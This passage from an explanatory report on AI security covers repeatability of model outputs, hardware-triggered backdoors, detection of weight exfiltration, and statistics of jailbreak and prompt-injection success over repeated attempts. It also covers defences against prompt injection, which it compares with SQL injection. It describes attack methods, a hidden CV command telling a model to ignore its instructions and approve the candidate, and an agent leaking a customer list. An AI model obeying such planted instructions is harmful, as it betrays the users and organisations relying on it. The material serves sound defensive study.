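The researchers still found smaller numerical effects when they switched individual optimizations on and off. Some changed the DeepSeek model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points, a net change of only seven answers. One cause was a race condition. When two tokens had exactly equal scores, an engine called LMDeploy chose between them based on the timing of its parallel calculations. Thinking Machines had ruled out race conditions as the general explanation for varying answers, but they evidently occur in some engines.

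On JailbreakBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate (the share of prompts that succeeded, averaged over repeated runs) for the same DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B, the other model tested, resisted consistently on every engine. Pape and colleagues did not work out how much of the 8.9 points came from default settings and how much from arithmetic. Given the defaults' effect on the maths score, it would be premature to attribute the difference to rounding.

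The size of the variation matters more than its cause to anyone relying on a published jailbreak rate. The rate describes a model together with an engine and its settings, and researchers often don't say which engine they used. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves without sharing any code, and only 36 percent of those papers named the engine.

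Changing the hardware had a much smaller effect. Repeating the maths test on another type of NVIDIA GPU changed the DeepSeek model's score by less than one point on every engine. Ordinary differences between chips may therefore make little difference to average results, at least for this model and test.

The small average difference between two GPUs is less reassuring if someone has tampered with the model, because it would not reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model to appear only under a chosen condition. According to Pape and colleagues, recent security studies have used differences in arithmetic between platforms to activate backdoors. Such a backdoor can stay inactive everywhere except on its target hardware, so an auditor who tests on other hardware could run thousands of prompts without triggering it. An auditor who has reason to distrust a model's supplier therefore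 needs to test on the same chips and engine as the finished product.

### Replaying an incident

Suppose an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, and investigators find a suspicious message in the agent's context. To test whether the message caused the leak, they could run the request again without it. If the agent now behaves properly, the message may have been responsible, but the change could also have come from a lighter load on the server. With deterministic inference, the original request would reproduce the leak every time, so a different result without the message would show that the message had made the difference.

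Sampling can be repeatable even at temperatures above zero. Software that samples tokens calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. In one common method, each token is assigned a section of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and the software picks the token whose section contains the random number. In the earlier example, the three tokens had probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the second token covers 0.67 to 0.91. A random number of 0.70 therefore selects the second token, and reusing the seed selects it again. If the number falls almost exactly on 0.67, a rounding difference can move the boundary enough to change which of the first two tokens is selected.

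*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to detect an intruder who has taken over a server and is smuggling out the model's parameters by hiding them in normal-looking answers. A trusted machine recomputes the answers from the same seeds and looks for tokens that the model would not have chosen. The main difficulty is that serving non-determinism causes some honest tokens to fail to match, so the method estimates how likely each token would be under normal variation instead of requiring an exact match. The paper estimates that this would still slow the theft of one 30-billion-parameter model by a factor of more than 200.

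The same reasoning applies to investigating incidents like the emailed customer list, although the scheme wasn't designed for that. Outputs that don't repeat exactly can still provide useful evidence if someone has measured how much they normally vary. The smaller that variation is, the less an intruder can hide in it.

For a full replay, investigators need the original setup as well as batch-invariant arithmetic, because changing the GPU or the software version can alter the rounding. They also need logs of what an agent read as well as what it did, since a web page it read may have changed. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control these things. Pape and colleagues warn that providers may change the engine, the hardware or the model itself without telling anyone.

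### What a single answer can hide

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, January 2026) argues against making determinism the default when running or testing language models. It points out that a model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that a test at temperature zero shows only one of them.

Joshi and colleagues argue that testing at temperature zero can miss harmful answers, a problem they call concealed risk. Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request at temperature zero, but 1 percent of its sampled answers to that request would be harmful. A tester who works at temperature zero will record no risk, even after repeating the test a thousand times. If the product uses sampling, about one in a hundred users who make that request will get a harmful answer, and a user who keeps asking is more likely to get one. Perfect repeatability could make the problem worse,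 because a thousand identical refusals look like very strong evidence that the model is safe.

The paper also reports that the safest-looking of seven models gave harmful answers to 3 percent of adversarial prompts at temperature zero, but to 28 percent when the attacker could choose from eight sampled answers. These figures should carry little weight because the accompanying description refers to simulations. The argument doesn't depend on them, since it follows from how sampling works.

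However, it mainly argues against using temperature zero. That setting is separable from the deterministic inference that Thinking Machines built, though Joshi and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. A tester can switch on batch-invariant arithmetic, sample 1,000 answers with 1,000 different seeds, and record each seed. If the 412th answer is harmful, the tester has found a risk that temperature zero would have hidden and can reproduce the answer exactly for whoever has to fix it.

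The disagreement is smaller than the paper's subtitle suggests. Joshi and colleagues claim there that "deterministic inference kills", but they accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing. For normal use they propose a weaker standard, in which individual answers may vary but each kind of answer keeps the same frequency across seeds, hardware and batch sizes. This standard is better for tests that estimate risk, while exact repeatability is more useful when investigators need to recover a particular answer after something has gone wrong.

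A product that always runs at temperature zero is a partial exception, because a test at that setting shows the answer users will normally receive, apart from occasional changes caused by server load.

### Why a repeatable model can still be attacked

Deterministic inference makes a model give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, but attackers still choose what to send. Adversarial examples, for instance, work against image classifiers that always give the same image the same label. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from a deterministic model will get that answer whenever anyone sends it.

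Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that determinism makes an exploit dependable once someone has found it. With an open model, an attacker could search for a working prompt on a private copy, unseen by the target's owner. If the target runs the same model with the same engine and arithmetic, the attacker would know the prompt works before sending it. Variation on the server would make the result a little less certain, but an attacker whose prompt fails once in fifty attempts can send it again.

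Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't limit an attacker to one attempt. They can add a space, replace a word or change the punctuation, and each version is a new input that may get a different answer, as with the separators that Su and colleagues varied. An attacker who can't predict which version will work gets a hundred chances by sending a hundred versions to a repeatable model. This differs from drawing a hundred random samples, but it gives them the same number of chances.

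Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be able to use the variations that serving introduces into a model's output to learn about the provider's hardware, batch size or current load. Auditors can compare outputs in a similar way to detect that a provider has quietly replaced a model with a cheaper version.

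## Counting successful attacks over repeated attempts: the tests of Claude Opus 5

An attacker whose prompt fails can usually try another, so a success rate means little unless the tester also states how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, a document describing how it had tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives prompt injection results for both single and repeated attempts, and the difference is large.

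### Fifteen tries with ready-made attacks

One of the tests is a benchmark of indirect prompt injection that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. In each of 28 scenarios, an agent does a realistic job, such as coding, and reads material in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data or making a payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that participants in a competition wrote to break leading models and that transferred well from one model to another.

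A single attack had a 0.2 percent chance of success against Opus 5. With 15 attempts the chance rose to 2.0 percent.

| Model | Developer | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
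| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, so an attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against Sol than with fifteen against Opus 5.

Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but tested rival models through their public services, which may include safeguards that would favour the rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because it was one of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks, so Anthropic does not treat its result as directly comparable. The best scores are also based on few successful attacks. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, the 0.2 percent single-attempt rate for Opus 5 represents about two successes.

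Some later models have reached similar scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, covered 78 models by December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon. The figure was 94.3 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which Nvidia lets anyone download. iAfrica places Anthropic's models "close behind" Google's but gives no separate injection figure for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5. Argon's 2.3 percent is not directly comparable with the 2.0 percent for Opus 5, because Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of the benchmark.

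### Forty coding scenarios, 200 attempts each

Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. Shade refined its attacks on older models in 40 scenarios, then attacked each new model 200 times in each of those scenarios, for a total of 8,000 attempts per model.

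The results below are for models with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Probes are detectors that inspect tool outputs and flag text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
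| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Without probes, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56 percent). It succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5 percent).

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell by a factor of more than twelve, but the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. A company with thousands of agents that each meet an occasional attack should look mainly at the attempt rate, from which it can estimate how many incidents to expect. A company guarding one valuable system against a persistent attacker needs the scenario rate.

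Scenario counts are also noisy. With probes switched on, slightly fewer attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. A filter that only blocks attacks shouldn't make new scenarios vulnerable, so the increase is more likely due to chance. If attacks in a scenario have a true success rate of 0.5 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 200 attempts will succeed, so the scenario may be counted as vulnerable in one run of the test but not in the next. The sample of scenarios is also small. If the 40 scenarios are typical of some wider set of coding jobs, successful attacks in 13 of them are compatible with a vulnerable share of anywhere from about 20 to 48 percent of that set.

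### Why the average predicts too much

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.56 percent and *k* = 200, the chance that all the attempts fail is 0.9944²⁰⁰, or about 0.33. The formula therefore predicts that Shade would break about 67 percent of the scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but Shade broke 13.

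The same thing happens in other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an earlier Claude model at three numbers of attempts, and the gap widens as the attacker makes more attempts.

| Test | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
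| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula fails because *p* differs between scenarios. If attacks succeed in 2 percent of attempts at one scenario and never succeed at another, the average is 1 percent, and the formula predicts an 87 percent chance of breaking each scenario within 200 attempts. The attacker would actually break about half of the scenarios, because the first is almost certain to be broken and the second can't be. Extra successes against a weak scenario raise the average without increasing the number of broken scenarios, so when *p* varies and the attempts at each scenario are independent, using the average in the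 formula always predicts too many broken scenarios.

That condition matters because *p* rises if an attacker learns from each failure, so the attacker can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Sending an identical input again to a perfectly repeatable model, however, gains the attacker nothing.

### A distribution instead of an average

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single *p* with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its height at *p* is proportional to

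*p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1)

and its average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1 and β is well above it, the curve piles up near zero, which describes a test where most scenarios are very hard to break and a few are easy.

A scenario with success probability *p* survives *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Multiplying the curve by this factor just changes the second exponent from β − 1 to β + *k* − 1, so the result is another Beta curve. The area under it, compared with the original area, gives the share of scenarios still unbroken:

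*S*(*k*) = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+*k*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+*k*)] ≈ *C* × *k*^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. The approximation on the right holds once *k* is reasonably large. It is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor each time, which is one half when α = 0.3.

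In the simplest case, where α and β are both 1, all values of *p* are equally common and the share of scenarios still unbroken after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1). After nine attempts, that share is 10 percent. If every scenario had the average *p* of 50 percent, only 0.2 percent would still be unbroken.

The power law comes from the hardest scenarios. After *k* attempts, the scenarios where no attack has succeeded are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*k*. For large *k*, the share of a Beta distribution below 1/*k* is roughly proportional to (1/*k*)^α. Attacks have already succeeded in the easy scenarios by then, so their exact success rates no longer affect the shape of the curve.

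Feng and colleagues studied jailbreaks and measured success per harmful request instead of per injection scenario. Hughes and colleagues had shown in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that an automatic attacker that keeps varying a forbidden request succeeds more often as attempts increase, roughly following a power law. Feng and colleagues wanted to predict the success rate after many attempts without having to make them all. They used 159 requests, three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automatic judges that decide whether an answer is harmful. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests for which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts, then compared the predictions with real results.

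The Beta method's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's success rate in the 100 attempts into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because it gives a success rate of zero to every request for which the first 100 attempts failed, and so predicts that no later attempt will succeed. In one comparison, the attack method of Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 92.6 percent of requests within 1,000 attempts, while the simple method had predicted 77.2 percent and the Beta method 89.4 percent.

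Risk grows faster at large *k* when α is larger. The paper states at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts its own formula. The value of α depends on the model, attack, judge and set of requests together, so it can't serve as a general safety score for a model.

A Beta curve with α = 0.21 and β = 37 reproduces both coding results for Opus 5, an average of 0.56 percent and 13 broken scenarios out of 40. This match is unsurprising, because two adjustable parameters can usually match two numbers. A much cruder assumption fits equally well. If 27 scenarios were impossible to break and Shade had a 1.7 percent chance per attempt against each of the other 13, the average would be the same and Shade would break nearly all of the 13.

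The two assumptions lead to different predictions for a more persistent attacker. With 1,000 attempts per scenario, the Beta curve predicts about 20 broken scenarios, while the cruder version still predicts 13. The published totals aren't enough to tell which prediction is closer. Knowing the number of successes in each of the 13 scenarios would help, since a Beta distribution predicts a very uneven spread.

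### Does the exponent stay constant?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that attack success doesn't follow a fixed power law. He measured how the share of unbroken prompts fell as the number of varied attempts increased, and calculated the exponent at each point on the curve. It rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the attempts leaves 93 percent of the remaining prompts unbroken when the exponent is 0.1, but only 25 percent when it is 2.

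A rise at the start is consistent with the Beta model, whose exponent also starts low and approaches α only as attempts accumulate. The lack of a plateau is harder to reconcile with the model.

In Biroli's explanation, which borrows from the physics of barriers, each prompt has a barrier of height *E*, and an attempt succeeds with probability of about *e*^(−*E*). The heights follow a bell curve across prompts, which makes very high barriers much rarer than they are under the Beta model. An attacker who has succeeded on most of the prompts therefore has fewer extremely hard ones left than a fixed power law would predict.

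Biroli fitted his model to results from up to 100 varied attempts per prompt on two small Qwen models and used it to predict results up to 10,000 attempts. Its estimates of the share of prompts still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, however, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By the time their accuracy differed, fewer than one prompt in a thousand remained unbroken, so the disagreement would have made little practical difference. It could matter more for a model as resistant as Opus 5, for which most scenarios are still unbroken after 200 attempts. If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate what a very persistent attacker achieves.

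Biroli also disputes a finding by Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, who reported in 2026 that the power law eventually changes to much faster, exponential growth. Any finite test will show this change. When only the hardest of 400 prompts has yet to succeed, the curve describes that one prompt, and the chance that a single prompt has still not succeeded falls exponentially with repeated attempts. Biroli took random subsets of his prompts and found that the change came later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test causes it. Other things being equal, the change will come after fewer attempts in a benchmark with 28 or 40 scenarios than in one with 400.

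His experiments also separate two kinds of repetition that an overall success rate combines. An attacker can send a new version of the prompt or ask for another random answer to the same version. At first both helped about equally, but repeating the same version began to help less after between two and fifteen answers, according to the values he fitted for four safety-trained models. A tester who gets a refusal and samples the same wording another 500 times therefore learns much less than one who tries 500 different wordings.

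The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and a single set of harmful prompts. Most of the attacks added random noise to the vectors inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a hosted service. Nobody has yet shown that either curve describes prompt injection against a model like Opus 5.

### When no attack succeeds

Twenty-seven of the coding scenarios survived all 200 attempts against Opus 5. Their observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still leaves at least a 5 percent chance of this result satisfies

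(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For a scenario in which all 200 attempts failed, the limit is 1.5 percent, almost three times the average success rate over all 40 scenarios.

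The regression test for the 31-character user name needed only one run, because the corrected line of code would reject the name every time. Suppose engineers retrain a model to resist an attack that used to work 0.56 percent of the time, then run the attack again. If the retraining had no effect at all, the test would still come out clean

- 99 percent of the time with one run,
- 95 percent of the time with 10 runs,
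- 33 percent of the time with 200 runs.

They would need about 535 runs without a successful attack to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate was now below 0.56 percent. Confirming a partial improvement is harder. To have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.28 percent from one of 0.56 percent, they would need over 8,000 attempts before the change and as many after it, which is more than Shade made against each model in the whole coding test. Few teams can run this many attempts for every known attack whenever they update a model, so in practice a regression test will catch flaws that return at a high rate but miss many that return at a low rate.

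The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to a test in which no attack worked in any of 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. By the rule of three, up to 2.3 percent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to those attacks. This is a very good result, but it is not enough evidence to call the problem solved.

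The limit of 3/*n* only covers trials like the ones in the test. If an attacker later invents a different kind of attack, the earlier clean runs provide no limit on its success rate. Anthropic similarly believes that fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

### Deciding what counts as a success

All these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a successful attack. This is easy in some agent tests, because ordinary code can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file. Jailbreak tests usually rely on another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and these judges disagree widely.

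Biroli had two of these judges label the same answers. Granite Guardian marked 4.4 percent as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier 0.3 percent. A human reviewer then checked 500 answers without knowing the judges' verdicts. The reviewer agreed with only 14 percent of Granite Guardian's harmful verdicts on one Qwen model and with 79 percent of HarmBench's. Kadadekar's review of changed refusals pointed to the same weakness in automated judges.

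Scoring errors accumulate over repeated attempts. On these figures, Granite Guardian wrongly flags about 3.8 percent of answers. If the errors fell evenly across prompts, 98 percent of prompts would appear broken within 100 attempts even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A growth curve can therefore reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the model's weaknesses. Biroli repeated his analysis with stricter labels, and his main findings about the shape of the curve held, but he warns that the absolute levels aren't rates of harm as a person would judge it.

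The judges also missed harmful answers. The reviewer found harm in 3 percent of the answers that both judges had passed, with a margin of error from 1 to 9 percent. If the reviewed sample was typical, even 1 percent of those would be more harmful answers than Granite Guardian correctly caught, because the judges passed the great majority of answers.

Feng and colleagues' results also depend on the judge. Within 1,000 attempts, the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 97.6 percent of requests according to one judge and 88.0 percent according to the other. The number of attempts can also change which attack ranks higher. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack called ADV-LLM succeeded more often than the Best-of-N method on the first attempt, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by the fifteenth and led by 92.6 percent to 75.2 percent after 1,000. A comparison of two attacks, or two models, at a single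 number of attempts may therefore not hold at another.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts broke a model. Each user message counted as an attempt, so someone who took twenty messages to get one harmful answer could add nineteen failures and one success. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26 percent) broke a model at least once.

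### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

Anthropic describes its repeated-attempt tests as deliberately permissive. Shade practised on the same scenarios it later attacked and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt increases the chance that someone will notice. On this view, the result of 13 broken scenarios out of 40 overstates the danger to an ordinary company.

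The argument is reasonable for an attacker who has to send 200 suspicious emails to the same office. It is weaker for an attacker who can practise elsewhere, for instance on a private copy of an open model. Many companies also use the same commercial coding agents, so an attacker could buy a subscription, set up a project similar to the target's and test attacks there first. The attacker might know enough about the target's configuration for this to work, even without knowing every detail.

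An indirect injection can also reach many victims with only one attempt against each. Anthropic points out that a single instruction planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents each read it once and the average success rate is 0.2 percent, the attacker can expect 20 successes. That expected number is the same even if the attempts aren't independent. But if the agents and their jobs are nearly identical, their results will tend to agree, so the attack may fail against almost all of them or succeed against thousands.

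## A CV that gives orders: prompt injection compared with SQL injection

Prompt injection can work even when the code contains no mistakes. David C of the NCSC gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a language model to judge whether each CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate hides a command in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A recruiter would not see the command, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

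The attack resembles SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and is now rare on websites because programmers have a complete remedy. In December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection may never have one.

### The same query, built in two ways

SQL is the language in which most programs query databases. In an example adapted from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a widely used guide for web developers, a program looks up a customer's balance by pasting the typed name into a command:

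```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

If a visitor types `tom' OR '1'='1` instead of `tom`, the command becomes

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer's balance.

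A parameterised query has a gap where the name should go:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program first fixes the structure of this command, which finds the rows whose name equals some value, and then passes in the typed text separately. The database compares the whole string `tom' OR '1'='1` with each name, finds no such customer and returns nothing. Choosing different characters doesn't help the attacker, because the database never treats any part of the value as a command.

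This guarantee is narrow. Table names, column names and sort orders can't be parameters, so OWASP recommends checking them against a list of permitted values. A visitor can also type another customer's name, and the query will return that customer's balance unless another check prevents it.

### Why a prompt has no equivalent

A developer can write a prompt that looks like a parameterised query, with the scoring instruction in the system prompt and the CV in a separate message. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, recommends this layout for tasks such as summarising a text. But the model still receives both as a single sequence of tokens. With a parameterised query, the database fixes the command before the value arrives. A model has no such stage, so its output depends on the instruction and the CV together.

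Developers can mark the data, train the model to give priority to instructions, or try to detect attacks. David C points out that a model only predicts the next token, and in his view all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make it.

A database can compare two names without knowing what either means, whereas a model has to interpret the CV, and the CV's meaning is supposed to affect the score. "Led a team of twelve" should probably raise it and "approve this candidate" should not, but both are ordinary English and no formal grammar separates them. A statement such as "The hiring manager has already approved this candidate" might work just as well as a command. David C similarly warns against filters that block known phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack.

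### The confused deputy

David C's term "inherently confusable deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file in which the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the records.

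Hardy points out that the code for saving debugging information was originally correct. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using. His solution was a capability, an object that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. A user with no right to change the billing records could not supply a capability for them.

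In the recruitment system, the model has the recruiter's authority to approve candidates, but it also reads text they supply. The compiler's programmers could fix their problem because separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging information, so each could use its own capability. No piece of code in a model links an approval to the sentence that caused it. The developer can take away the model's authority to approve candidates, but while the model has it, a CV may influence how the model uses it. David C therefore advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

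### Marking the data

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tried to make the boundary more obvious to the model. The Microsoft researchers tested three ways of marking untrusted text:

- Delimiting puts symbols before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so "led a team" becomes "led^a^team".
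- Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which more capable models can read.

The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without any defence, the attack succeeded on 50 to 60 percent of the documents. Delimiting roughly halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1 percent, and encoding reduced it to zero. However, encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks. GPT-4 still performed well with it.

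All of the attacks were variations on one simple idea, and nobody adapted them to the defence. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who knows the closing symbol can put it in the document, much as the SQL attacker typed a quotation mark. For datamarking, they suggest a new random mark for each request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible marks, so guessing the right one is impractical. But even a mark that nobody can forge only identifies which text is data, and the model may still follow an instruction in that text.

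The researchers also said they had no clear understanding of why marking helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a partial explanation. There, inserting marks into emails every eight characters was effective mainly because it broke up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If so, the marks worked partly by garbling the attack, which is different from teaching the model to recognise data.

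### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues tried to build the priority into the model. In their hierarchy, the developer's system message ranks above the user's messages, and text from tools, such as web pages, ranks lowest. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar.

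To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split up requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The resulting version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better in all the main tests, by up to 63 percent, and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of the training. But it also refused more harmless requests that were written to look like attacks, and the researchers thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

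Training of this kind makes the labels more valuable to an attacker, because a wrong label can do more damage when a model has learned to follow privileged text more reliably. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points to an attack that forges role markers so that a tool's output appears to have a higher rank.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a formal measure of the boundary. They treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. A probe *x* is a small extra task that can go in either place. The separation score is

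sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

where *D* measures the difference between two probability distributions over possible outputs, and E means the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero, because it would receive the same text wherever the probe went.

Nobody can calculate this average over all possible texts, so the researchers use probes with a telltale answer. In one example, the model must judge the sentiment of a comment about a disappointing product launch, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in the output unless the model answers the probe.

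Two percentages summarise the results. Utility is the share of probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction. Separation is the share of those answered probes that the model does not answer when they are in the data. A model that answers 80 of 100 probes in the instruction, and still answers 60 of those 80 in the data, has a utility of 80 percent and a separation of 25 percent.

The researchers tested nine models on 9,160 items. They also searched for the prompt that best explained the boundary to each model, and trained the seven open models to respect it. Each cell below gives separation first and utility second.

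| Model | No special measures | Best prompt | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

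Extra training gave the open models high separation but made them worse at following legitimate instructions. Gemma 2B's good initial score may also be misleading, since Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate better because they struggle to do two tasks at once.

GPT-4 with a good prompt is the exception and scores high on both measures. It may have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used GPT-4 to help create the test. It still answered about 400 probes that it should have treated as data.

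These models are old, but a more recent result follows the same pattern. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training models on several levels of priority improved separation roughly fivefold, but left them vulnerable on 11.8 to 13.9 percent of the same test. The evaluation also checks that the models give real answers, because a model that refused every request would never say "murder" and would otherwise appear to separate perfectly.

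The probes are harmless questions, and nobody chose their wording to defeat a particular model. A separation score therefore measures how readily a model follows stray instructions, but an attacker can search for wordings that work far better than the average probe.

### A separate channel for data

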